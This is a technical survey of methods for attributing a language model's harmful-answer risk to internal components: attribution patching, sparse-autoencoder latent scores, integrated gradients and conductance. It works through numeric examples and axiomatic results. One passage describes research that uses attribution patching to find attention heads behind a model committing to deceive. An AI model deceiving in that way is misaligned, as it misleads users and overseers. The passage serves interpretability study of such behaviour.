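Scores can be added over a complete cut, a set of components such that every path from the prompt to the output passes through exactly one of them. Leino and colleagues use a similar idea called a slice, which divides the network into one function that computes internal values from the input and another that computes the output from those values alone. They require a neuron's influence to be the same in any two slices that treat the neuron identically. The choice of cut therefore doesn't change a component's sensitivity, but it determines which other components' scores can be added to its own.

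In a language model, the residual stream complicates this because it carries information past each layer. Suppose the number of failures per thousand answers equals the final total in the stream. A head adds 10 to the stream, and a later neuron reads this and adds another 5, so there are 15 failures. Removing the head removes both contributions, so its score is 15. The neuron's score is 5, and the two scores sum to 20 rather than 15 because both include the neuron's contribution.

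We can divide the 15 consistently in two ways. The first is to cut the network just after the head, which gives the head all 15. The second is to cut it at the very end and count only what each component writes directly into the final total, which gives the head 10 and the neuron 5. The second way covers every layer but leaves out the head's effect through the neuron. A cut in the middle of the network must also include whatever earlier layers have written into the stream, or the scores will add up to less than the total.

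The full effects of heads and neurons can't be added together even within one layer, because the feed-forward block takes the heads' output as input, so the sum would count some effects twice. The full effects of one neuron's activations at different positions in the text can be added, because the feed-forward block processes the positions in parallel. Double counting also occurs with weights. If R is the product of two weights and an input, multiplying either weight by its gradient gives R, so the two results add up to 2R.

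A developer can still rank components across layers, as Li and Subramani do, but cannot justify statements such as "layer 5 causes 30% of the risk and layer 20 causes 40%" unless both figures come from the same complete cut.

### The error a sparse autoencoder leaves

An autoencoder reconstructs activations only approximately. Marks and colleagues therefore write an activation vector as

activation = sum of latents + constant + error.

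In their small model, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found errors ranging from 6% at the first layer to 53% at a late one.

Omitting the error can badly distort an allocation because the error's share of the variance may differ greatly from its share of the risk. Suppose an activation vector has length 1, and the error, which is the part the latents miss, is at right angles to the reconstruction and makes up 5% of the squared length. The reconstruction then has length 0.97 and the error 0.22. If the harm score rises by 0.1 per unit along the reconstruction and by 1 per unit along the error, the reconstruction contributes 0.10 and the error contributes 0.22, about 70% of the total.

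Marks and colleagues solve this by treating each error as a component with its own score, so nothing drops out of the sum. In their experiments, deleting the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A large error score is hard to act on because the error is a vector of unexplained activity, but it shows how much of the risk the latents fail to explain. They noticed that better autoencoders generally left a smaller share of the effect in the errors. The constant also needs a score if the baseline is zero, but it cancels out if the baseline is the activation on another prompt.

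Li and Subramani compute the autoencoders' reconstruction error once, on the original prompt, and hold it fixed while they switch off latents. The network with the autoencoders therefore reproduces the original outputs exactly when no latents are switched off. But if an earlier latent contributed to a later layer's error, that contribution remains after the latent is switched off, so the measured effect of removing the latent may be too small.

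### Zero, average or another prompt

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on a harmful request, and the gradient of the harm score with respect to that activation is 0.05. With a baseline of zero, the neuron's first-order score is 0.05 × (2 − 0) = 0.10. If the baseline is its average activation, and that average is 3, the score is 0.05 × (2 − 3) = −0.05. If the baseline is its activation on a harmless version of the same request, and that activation is also 2, the score is 0.

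All three are correct because each compares the neuron's activation with a different state. The neuron's current activation makes the answer more harmful than it would be if the neuron were off, but less harmful than it would be at the neuron's usual activation. It doesn't contribute to the difference in harm between the harmful request and the harmless one.

Zero is a natural baseline for a latent, which is inactive on most text. It is harder to justify for an attention head, whose output may never be close to zero in normal use. Setting many heads to zero can make the network write nonsense, and its low risk in that state is little evidence of which heads cause harm.

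An average keeps each component closer to its normal range, but it can hide a neuron's contribution to aggregate risk. A neuron's differences from its average sum to zero over the prompts used to compute that average. If the gradient is the same on all of these prompts, the neuron's average score is zero even if it causes a great deal of harm. The average should therefore come from a different set of prompts, such as ordinary harmless requests.

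A counterfactual baseline takes the component's value from a paired prompt. Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers" to find which components determine the verb's form. Components that respond equally to both prompts score zero, which excludes much of the model's general language processing from the results. In Li and Subramani's experiments, only 10,700 to 31,100 of Gemma's 425,984 latents received a nonzero score on any one prompt. But Arora, Wu and colleagues note that for many behaviours nobody knows how to construct suitable pairs, and the scores explain only the difference within each pair. For weights, the baseline comes from an earlier version of the model, such as one from before safety training.

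When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros, the losses in accuracy correlated with the original losses at 0.97 for groups of heads and blocks and at 0.86 for groups of neurons. This suggests that the choice between zeros and averages matters little for conclusions about large groups of important units, but it could still change the sign of a single neuron's score.

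### Stating what is being explained

Leino and colleagues require the analyst to specify the slice, the output to explain (the quantity of interest), and the inputs to average over (the distribution of interest). For a failure risk, the quantity of interest could be the probability of a harmful answer, and the distribution of interest could be the stated distribution of prompts.

The most influential components can differ depending on the quantity being attributed. Leino and colleagues used VGG16, an image classifier, on pictures of sports cars. When the quantity was the score for "sports car", the two most influential units in one layer responded to a wheel and the side of the car. When it was the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the hard roof. In a language model, comparing failing answers with acceptable ones is likewise a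 way to find the components that distinguish the two.

They also tested whether influence identifies useful units. For a given class of image, they kept only the units in one layer with the strongest positive and negative influence and set the rest to zero. This raised the share of chainsaw pictures that the network recognised from 14% to 71%. Choosing units by how active they were raised it to only 21%, so a unit's activity is a poor substitute for its effect on the output.

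The distribution matters because averaging can hide large effects. If a neuron's gradient is 0.1 on 90% of prompts and −0.9 on the other 10%, its average influence is zero. A developer who looks only at the average would miss that the neuron strongly suppresses harm on a minority of prompts. Computing influence separately for different kinds of prompt would reveal this.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that this kind of influence can have the wrong sign. In their example, a unit turns an input of 1 into −1 and passes that on as the output. Its influence is +1, although the output fell from 0 to −1. That value is correct as a sensitivity, which is all Leino and colleagues intend influence to be. Multiplying it by the unit's change from its baseline gives −1, the figure needed for dividing up a risk. The framework of Leino and colleagues includes a baseline only through the choice of distribution,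 for example if the analyst averages over points between a baseline input and the actual one.

### Choices to fix in advance

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of attribution methods that none is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Their survey covers scores for inputs, but internal components require even more choices. A developer should make these before seeing any scores, because otherwise it is easy to settle on whichever baseline gives the expected answer. For the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a full specification might be:

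- **Risk:** the probability that a randomly sampled answer scores at least 0.75 with a named judge.
- **Prompts:** Angell and colleagues' 313 requests, with equal weight.
- **Components:** the 32 heads of one layer, together with whatever the residual stream already carries at that point.
- **Positions:** the sum over all tokens in the prompt and the answer.
- **Baseline:** each component's average output on a separate set of harmless requests.
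- **Averaging:** signed scores, with separate results for each type of request.
- **Scoring rule:** either a single gradient at the actual state or a path-integrated score.

If the components were latents instead of heads, the specification would also have to include which autoencoder was used and whether its reconstruction error is recomputed or held fixed during interventions.

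## Scoring every component with one backward pass

Activation patching directly measures the effect of removing a component, but it requires rerunning the network once for each component. The first-order score estimates this effect for every component from a single backward pass.

### A straight-line estimate of removal

Let R(a) be the harm score when a component has activation a and the network recomputes everything after it. Call the baseline a₀, and let g be the gradient of R at the actual activation. A Taylor expansion gives the harm score at the baseline as

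R(a₀) = R(a) + g·(a₀ − a) + ½(a₀ − a)·H(a₀ − a) + …,

where H contains the second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. If the gradient is nearly constant between the two activations, the terms from H onwards are small. Dropping them and rearranging gives

R(a) − R(a₀) ≈ g·(a − a₀).

The left side is the removal effect and the right side is the first-order score. (Many papers subtract in the other order, which reverses the sign.)

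For example, a head's output might have two entries, 3 and 1. Both entries average 1 on harmless requests, and the gradient of the harm score is 0.02 for the first entry and −0.5 for the second. With the averages as the baseline, the head's score is 0.02 × (3 − 1) + (−0.5) × (1 − 1) = 0.04. The second entry contributes nothing because it equals its average, even though changing it could affect the harm score far more than changing the first.

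Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain that a bare gradient identifies the components that could push the model most strongly towards an answer, while the gradient times the activation difference identifies those that were also active and so did push it. They therefore suggest computing scores on answers the model itself produced, not on text from elsewhere.

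The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the activation of every component.
2. Get the baselines, either by running a paired prompt or from stored averages.
3. Compute the harm score and run one backward pass, which gives the gradient for every recorded activation.
4. For each component, multiply the gradient by the difference from the baseline, and add up the products over the entries of the vector and the positions in the text.
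5. Average the results over the prompts.

Some researchers, including Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*, take absolute values before averaging. This is useful when searching for important components, because it prevents positive and negative effects on different prompts from cancelling out. But it is wrong for dividing up a risk. A component that raises harm by 0.1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half adds nothing to the aggregate, yet its average absolute score is 0.1.

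If a judge scores whole sampled answers, step 3 uses the log-probability of the answer instead of the harm score. Imagine a multiplier on the head's difference from its baseline, equal to 1 when the head works normally and 0 when it sits at the baseline. By the policy-gradient identity, the derivative of expected harm with respect to this multiplier is

E[h · Σ g·(a − a₀)],

where h is the harm of the sampled answer, g is now the gradient of its log-probability, and the sum runs over positions. The developer therefore carries out step 4 for each answer, multiplies the result by the answer's harm and averages.

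### What the shortcut saves

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Activation patching needs 1,024 reruns per prompt, or 320,512 for Angell and colleagues' 313 requests. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Scoring all the heads with a paired prompt then takes about as much compute as four forward passes per request, about 1/256 of what activation patching needs. If the risk is a failure rate, measuring it directly takes even more compute, because the model has to write new answers with each head switched off.

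The compute saved grows with the number of components. Nanda calculates that scoring every head separately at each of 100 positions in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, would take about 30,000 times less compute with gradients than with patching. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, processes a 1,024-token prompt, which is too many to rerun the model once for each.

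### Attribution patching for components and connections

Nanda developed this technique while working at Anthropic and named it attribution patching. It is meant for exploration, where a researcher scores every component with little compute and then checks the highest-scoring ones with real patching. Overrating an unimportant component does little damage because the check exposes the error, but an important component with a low score may never be checked. Errors matter more when dividing up a risk, because an error in either direction changes the shares.

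*The Point of No Return* (2026) applies the technique to deception by comparing a sentence in which a model commits to deceiving with an honest continuation from the same point. For each head, the researchers multiply the difference in activations between the two continuations by the gradient on the deceptive one, then sum over the tokens of the sentence. Every deceptive token needs an honest counterpart, so they add more honest sentences when the honest continuation is too short.

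Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the score to edges, the connections between an earlier component and a later one. The residual stream is a sum, so an earlier component's part of a later component's input is just its own output. The score of an edge is therefore

(earlier component's activation − its baseline) · (gradient with respect to the later component's input),

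and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. The scores of all the edges leaving a component, including its direct edge to the output, add up to the component's own first-order score. In the earlier example, where a head adds 10 failures per thousand directly and 5 through a later neuron, its edge to the output scores 10 and its edge to the neuron scores 5, which together make 15.

Syed and colleagues also point out that some output measures can't be used. One is KL divergence, which measures how far a changed model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum for the unchanged model. The gradient is zero at that minimum, which makes every component's score zero.

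### OpenAI's latent attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, score sparse-autoencoder latents in one middle layer. They typically use an autoencoder with about two million latents, too many to test one at a time. For token t of the prompt, let a_t be the model's activation vector and ā the average activation vector over a large set of prompts. Let d_i be the direction of latent i, and g_t the gradient of the completion's log-loss, which is minus its log-probability. The score is

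δ = −(g_t·d_i) × ((a_t − ā)·d_i).

The first factor, with its minus sign, measures how much the completion's log-probability rises per unit the activation moves along the latent's direction. The second factor measures how far the activation is above its average along that direction. Their product estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the activation returned to that average.

They average the score over the prompt's tokens and subtract the same latent's score for an acceptable completion to the same prompt. Then they average these differences over many prompts and pairs of completions.

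In an invented example with a two-token prompt, latent A responds to aggressive language and latent B to requests for advice. The slopes in the table are −g_t·d_i, and each pair of numbers gives the values at the two tokens.

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from average | 2, 4 | 5, 3 |
| Slope for the harmful completion | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Average score, harmful completion | 0.5 | 0.8 |
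| Slope for the acceptable completion | −0.1, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.2 |
| Average score, acceptable completion | −0.2 | 0.75 |
| Difference in scores | 0.7 | 0.05 |

B scores higher than A on the harmful completion alone. But B supports both completions almost equally, because the model needs it to give any advice. A therefore scores much higher after the subtraction.

Both completions follow the same prompt, so the differences from the average are identical and only the slopes change. Averaging over many failing and acceptable answers gives the contrast F − A from the paired-completion identity, applied to one latent. This contrast estimates an effect on the log-odds of failure, and the developer has to multiply it by P(1 − P) to get an effect on the failure probability.

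This conversion can produce impossible numbers. Suppose the prompt fails 2% of the time and every pair of completions gives the values in the table. Latent A's difference is 1.4 when summed over both tokens instead of averaged. Multiplying by 0.02 × 0.98 gives an estimated fall of 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the original 2% risk. If the log-odds fell by 1.4, the failure probability would drop from 2% to 0.5%, a fall of 1.5 points. The estimate is too large because the probability curve flattens as it approaches zero.

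OpenAI used the formula to find latents to test, and it suits that purpose, but it would need changes before it could divide up a risk. It covers only the prompt's tokens, so it misses a latent that becomes active while the model writes its answer. It also measures the activation along each latent's direction instead of using the autoencoder's estimate of how active the latent is. If two latents point in nearly the same direction, each gets credit for almost the whole effect, so their scores add up to nearly twice that effect. Using the latents' own activations and also scoring the reconstruction error avoids this double counting.

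### Saturation

Saturation occurs when an activation is on a flat part of a curve and its baseline is not. Attention is especially prone to it. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position to produce an attention score for each. Softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. With only two positions, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the first score minus the second.

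If the gap is 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope of the curve is only 0.000335. Moving to a baseline gap of 0, where the weight is 0.5, lowers the weight by 0.4997. The first-order estimate of this drop is 8 × 0.000335, or 0.0027, which is nearly 200 times too small. A query or key that determines where the head attends can therefore get a score close to zero.

The estimate can also be too large. If the actual gap is 0 and the baseline gap is 8, the slope is 0.25 and the estimated change in the weight is 2, which is four times the true change and larger than any possible change in a weight. Syed and colleagues traced several of their largest overestimates to curves like this, which rise steeply at the actual activation and flatten toward the replacement.

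### Cancellation

A component can raise the harm score directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the removal effect is 0.10. But if the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the component's score is 0.01, which is ten times too small.

Kramár and colleagues identified this as a cause of missed components. It depends heavily on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many prompts reduces the problem.

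### Redistribution in attention

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) shows how softmax can hide a position's importance by moving its weight elsewhere. In the paper's example, an attention head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and reads the values 1, 1 and 0 from them, so its output is 1. Suppressing the first attention score moves that position's weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. Only suppressing both scores together changes the output.

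They derive the gradient for attention score j as

s_j · Σ s_k(v_j − v_k),

where s is the weight, v is the derivative of the output with respect to the weight, and the sum runs over the other positions k. In the example, the second position adds nothing to the sum because v is the same for both, and the third adds nothing because its weight is zero. The gradient is therefore zero. Edin and colleagues found cases of this kind on every input they tested, on average between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

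Here the gradient is zero, which correctly predicts the effect of suppressing one attention score. Activation patching on one score at a time would also give zero. The two scores matter only as a pair, so a better approximation of single removals won't detect their joint effect.

### Normalisation and products

In language models, layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block and before the final output. Doubling the whole stream doesn't change the rescaled version, so the gradient is zero along the stream's own direction, as Nanda explains.

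This is a problem for an allocation if a developer cuts the network at the very end, uses a baseline of zero and scores what each component wrote directly into the final stream. The scores then add up to the gradient times the whole stream, which is almost zero however high the risk is. Nanda suggests treating the rescaling factor as a constant during the backward pass, which removes the problem.

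When an input feeds both factors of a product, the first-order score counts its effect twice. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the first-order score is 360 because the gradient adds the input's effect through the query to its effect through the key.

Any of these errors can arise far from the component being scored. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond to the change, and that the curvature at a neuron's own activation function gives almost no information about it.

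### Changing the backward pass

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, makes two changes. The first is to recompute the attention weights exactly after replacing a query or key, and to use the gradient only from there on. In the saturation example, it would use the weight's true change of 0.4997 instead of the estimated 0.0027. This takes less compute than two forward passes for all queries and keys together.

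AtP\* deals with cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the scores. If the component in the cancellation example belongs to a 32-layer model and its indirect effect runs through a single layer, blocking that layer gives a score of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.01. AtP\* divides the total by 31, so the final score is 0.04. This makes the component easier to notice, but the score is still well below the removal effect of 0.10, and taking absolute values removes the sign. For averages over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the correction for queries and keys, and plain attribution patching for neurons. An aggregate risk is such an average, so the extra backward passes are probably not worth running.

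*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining predictions. The older method works backwards from the output and divides each quantity among the inputs that produced it, with rules designed to preserve the total. RelP treats the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants, and halves the gradient where two signals multiply in a feed-forward block. It needs no more passes than attribution patching.

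RelP replaces the slope of a neuron's activation function with the function's output divided by its input. For example, GELU, a common activation function, turns an input of 2 into 1.95. Its slope there is 1.09, so the gradient times the input gives 2.17, while RelP's coefficient of 0.977 gives exactly 1.95. RelP's result is exact because the baseline is zero. If the baseline input is −2, the output changes by 2.00, but RelP estimates 3.91, not much better than the gradient's 4.34.

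RelP approximated activation patching better than the plain gradient did, but the improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention blocks. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it gives no credit to a component that matters only by changing a later head's attention weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP only on predefined pairs of prompts with one-token outputs, and left free-form text, which includes most harmful answers, to future work.

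Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, is designed to estimate what happens when several interacting attention scores change together. During the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the attention weights more equal. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the values are again 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is the product of the first and third weights, 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and that product rises to 0.031, so the attribution score for a redundant position no longer vanishes.

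GIM also holds the normalisation factor constant and halves gradients at products, which corrects the 360 in the example to 180. Edin and colleagues concede that halving is crude, because a component may affect only the query or only the key. The original gradient then counts that component once, so halving the gradient makes the score too small.

They also concede that a joint effect isn't always the right thing to estimate, and that GIM assumes all the interacting scores change together. Zhang and Wang found that on 12 of 13 tasks, GIM estimated the effects of patching single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching did. GIM is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants to know what switching off one head would do, though it may be the better tool for finding heads that back each other up.

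## Integrating gradients so that the scores add up

Suppose two heads add a = 3 and b = 1 to the same quantity in the residual stream, and the number of failures per thousand answers is the square of their total, (a + b)² = 16. With baselines of zero, the heads' first-order scores are 24 and 8, and their removal effects are 15 and 7. The first pair adds up to 32 and the second to 22, so neither adds up to the 16 failures.

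The first-order scores are too high because they multiply each head's whole change by the gradient at the end, which is 8, even though the gradient rises steadily from 0 at the baseline. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), uses the average gradient along the way, which is 4. The scores are then 12 and 4, and they add up to 16.

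### The formula and its proof

Sundararajan and colleagues scored a network's inputs, but the same formula works for the components of any complete cut. Let component i have activation aᵢ and baseline aᵢ⁰, and let R be the harm score that the rest of the network computes from these activations. Move all the components together in a straight line from baseline to actual state:

a(t) = a⁰ + t(a − a⁰), with t running from 0 to 1.

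The path-integrated score of component i is

Sᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂R/∂aᵢ dt,

where the gradient is the one at a(t).

The proof of completeness takes two steps. Each component moves at the constant rate aᵢ − aᵢ⁰, so by the chain rule the harm score changes at the rate

dR/dt = Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ⁰) ∂R/∂aᵢ.

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes the total change in R, so

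Σ Sᵢ = R(a) − R(a⁰).

R must be continuous, which rules out a hard pass/fail threshold, and have a gradient at almost every point on the path. Kinks in activation functions are usually harmless because the path crosses them at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception in which R is the larger of two activations and both rise together from 0 to 1. The path then runs along the kink the whole way, so the scores are undefined.

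Completeness solves the saturation problem when only one component changes. In the earlier attention example, the integral gives the true change in the attention weight, 0.4997, instead of 0.0027.

The scores don't assign the baseline risk R(a⁰) to any component. If the failure rate is 1.6% in the actual state and 0.4% at the baseline, the scores add up to 1.2 percentage points. The total is negative if the baseline is riskier than the actual state. For example, if the baseline disables the model's refusals and the failure rate there is 5%, the scores add up to −3.4 points.

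Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier, so that one can ignore the remainder. They add that a low output isn't enough, because an image with tiny adversarial changes can also produce one, and the scores would then partly reflect those changes.

More of the risk stays unallocated if the components don't form a complete cut. The scores of the 32 heads in one Llama layer add up only to the effect of setting all 32 to their baselines together, which might lower the failure rate from 1.6% to 1.4%. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that removing all the attention heads or the whole feed-forward block from one layer of an image-classification transformer lowered its performance by only about 10%.

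### How many steps to take

In practice, a sum approximates the integral. The developer divides the path into m equal steps, sets the components to their values at the end of each step, and runs the rest of the network forwards and backwards to get the gradients. Each component's score is its average gradient over the m steps, multiplied by its difference from its baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to roughly R(a) − R(a⁰), and increasing m if they don't.

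In the attention example, the scores should add up to 0.4997, but they add up to 0.251 with four steps, 0.400 with ten and 0.490 with a hundred. The sums are too low because each step uses the gradient at its far end, where the curve has already flattened. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives 0.499 with only four steps, so it is worth trying before increasing m.

The scores can add up correctly even when individual scores are wrong, because one component's error can cancel another's. A better test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

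Integration saves no compute when there are few components. Fifty steps take about as much compute as 150 forward passes, whereas removing each of a layer's 32 heads takes only 32, so the reason to integrate in that case is completeness. For the 14,336 neurons in one of Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward blocks, the same 50 steps take nearly 100 times less compute than removing the neurons one by one. On Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion weights, Melander and colleagues needed about 8 seconds to score a layer on a 128-token input with ten steps, and 0.7 seconds with a single gradient.

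### Conductance

The straight path changes the hidden activations directly. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, changes the network's input instead. As the input moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, each hidden unit takes whatever values the network computes for it. The score of unit j, with activation yⱼ, is

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂R/∂yⱼ)(dyⱼ/dt) dt.

Dhamdhere and colleagues arrived at this by asking how much of the inputs' integrated gradients flows through each unit. Their formula contained the derivative of the unit with respect to every input, and their implementation was slow enough that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, pointed out that the chain rule combines all those derivatives into the single rate dyⱼ/dt. One can therefore record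 the unit's activation at each step and add up

(gradient at step k) × (activation at step k − activation at step k − 1).

This scores a whole layer with one forward and one backward pass per step.

Conductance compares each unit's activation with its activation on a particular baseline input. If the method instead follows a straight path in activation space, the developer can choose any activations as the baseline, such as each head's average output over harmless requests, even if no single input produces those averages.

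The two paths also take the network through different states. Halfway along the straight path, every component is halfway to its actual value, and no input may produce that combination of values. Every state on a conductance path comes from some input, but for a language model the intermediate inputs are blends of token vectors that don't correspond to any text, so these states may not be more realistic.

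A hidden unit's activation can also overshoot its final value and come back as the input changes. Suppose it rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0, and the gradient of the harm score with respect to the activation is 0.3 on the way up and 0.1 on the way down. The unit's conductance is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, even though its final activation equals its baseline and resetting it would change nothing. Integrating along a straight path from the layer's baseline activations to its final ones gives the unit a score of zero. Because conductance is complete, the other units' conductances in that layer must add up to 0.2 less than the total change in harm.

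Melander and colleagues used this kind of path, with ten steps, to score the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the scores instead of the activations, to find groups of channels that affect the output together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most relevant to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Removing a class completely took more channels when the groups were found from activations. For language models, the team has so far measured only how long the scores take to compute.

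### Completeness does not make a score a removal effect

Completeness fixes the sum of all the scores but not the sum of any subset. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed an image classifier's highest-scoring filters one at a time and compared the drop in its output with several scores. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for the gradient times the activation, which is the first-order score with a baseline of zero. They regard the higher correlation as partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is itself much like taking a gradient. But a developer who plans to switch off one component wants to know the effect of removing that component alone.

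Conductance was better than gradient times activation at finding filters that carry useful information about a class. When Dhamdhere and colleagues trained new classifiers on only the five filters each method ranked highest, accuracy over four tasks was 69% with conductance and 57% with the other method.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of a layer's neurons that differed most from their baselines and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first layer, the average error was 458 with integration and 457 with a single gradient; in the second, it was 256 and 255. Integration made practically no difference here, but the researchers had measured the output before the final softmax to avoid saturation, the main problem that integration solves. They warn that a single gradient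 may not do as well elsewhere.

### How the path changes the shares

For example, a layer might have two hidden units and a harm score equal to the product of their activations, F = y₁·y₂. Both activations start at 0 and end at 1, so F rises from 0 to 1. The gradient of F with respect to each activation is the other activation.

On the straight path, y₁ = y₂ = t, and each unit's score is

∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2.

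Now suppose that the first unit computes x and the second computes x², where x is the network's input. As x rises from 0 to 1, the units follow the path y₁ = t, y₂ = t². The first unit's score is

∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3,

and the second unit moves at the rate 2t, so its score is

∫₀¹ t·2t dt = 2/3.

Both pairs of scores add up to 1. For the same network and input, integrated gradients on the activations splits the total equally between the two units, while conductance gives more to the second. This is because the second unit rises mostly late in the path, when the first unit is already high and each further increase in the second adds more to the product.

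Other paths can produce any split. If y₂ = t⁹, the shares are 1/10 and 9/10. If the first unit reaches 1 before the second one moves, the second gets everything. Removing either unit would eliminate all the harm, so the removal effects give no reason to prefer one split over another, and every split passes the sum check.

Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Model Fit*, argues that the need to choose a path comes from non-linearity and is not a weakness of the method. This seems right, since the units produce the harm only jointly and any division of it is a convention. A statement such as "this neuron accounts for two thirds of the risk" is therefore incomplete without the path. The choice of path matters little when components interact weakly.

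### The same rule in economics

The straight-path formula comes from the problem of dividing the cost of a shared facility among its users, where a function gives the total cost of meeting their demands. In 1974, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the basis of a rule for doing this. Under the rule, all demands grow in the same proportion from zero to their actual levels, and each user pays the average marginal cost along the way for every unit they demand.

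If the demands are 3 and 1 and the cost is the square of their sum, the marginal cost rises from 0 to 8. The average price is therefore 4 per unit, and the users pay 12 and 4. These are the scores of the two heads at the start of this section. In a network, the components correspond to the users, their activations to the demands, and the harm score to the cost. When doubling every demand always doubles the cost, the marginal costs stay constant along the path, so a single gradient is enough. This special case is called Euler allocation.

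Sundararajan and colleagues used this link to argue that their method is in a sense the only reasonable one. They started from four conditions:

- The scores are complete.
- If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity).
- A variable that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- The scores depend only on the function that the network computes, not on how it computes it.

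For hidden components, the last condition can apply only to the part of the network after the cut, because the components are part of how the network computes its output.

They cited a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman for the claim that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path, always meet all four conditions. They then argued that only the straight path always gives equal scores to two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values.

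They conceded that averaging over several paths can meet the same conditions. For example, suppose the function is min(y₁, y₂), the smaller of two variables, and y₁ rises from 0 to 1 while y₂ rises from 0 to 3. The straight path attributes the whole change to y₁, because y₁ is smaller throughout. Raising one variable at a time and averaging over the two possible orders attributes 1/2 to each. They called the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

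### Correcting the uniqueness claim

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first step of the argument is false. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises, and it covers only rules that never give anyone a negative share. Neither restriction holds when attributing a neural network's output, because a higher activation can lower the output and a score can be negative.

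Without these restrictions, paths on which a component overshoots also satisfy the four conditions, and the theorem doesn't cover them. With the product y₁·y₂, for example, a path can raise y₂ to 2 while y₁ is still 0, then raise y₁ to 1, and finally lower y₂ to 1. The first unit's score is then 2 and the second's is −1. These add up to the correct total of 1, but the second score is negative even though raising that unit never lowers the product.

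Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding a condition. If moving any variable from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers the output, no variable may get a negative score. For smooth functions, they proved that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, the zero-score condition and this new condition are exactly the averages over paths on which no variable reverses direction. They extended the result to networks with kinks, with some technical restrictions. Conductance can violate the new condition because hidden units can overshoot their final values along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues don't reject conductance for this, and cite it as evidence that paths with reversals are useful.

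The second step of the original argument also had a gap, which Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found in 2021. The symmetry condition applies only when two variables have equal baselines and equal actual values. A method could therefore satisfy the condition by following the straight path in those cases, even if it followed a curved path in all others.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by also requiring that the scores stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The straight path is then the only single path that qualifies among those on which no variable turns back. They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method that meets certain other sets of conditions. One set includes proportionality, which requires each variable's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baselines are zero. Another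 requires that if one variable's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere, its score per unit of change must be as well.

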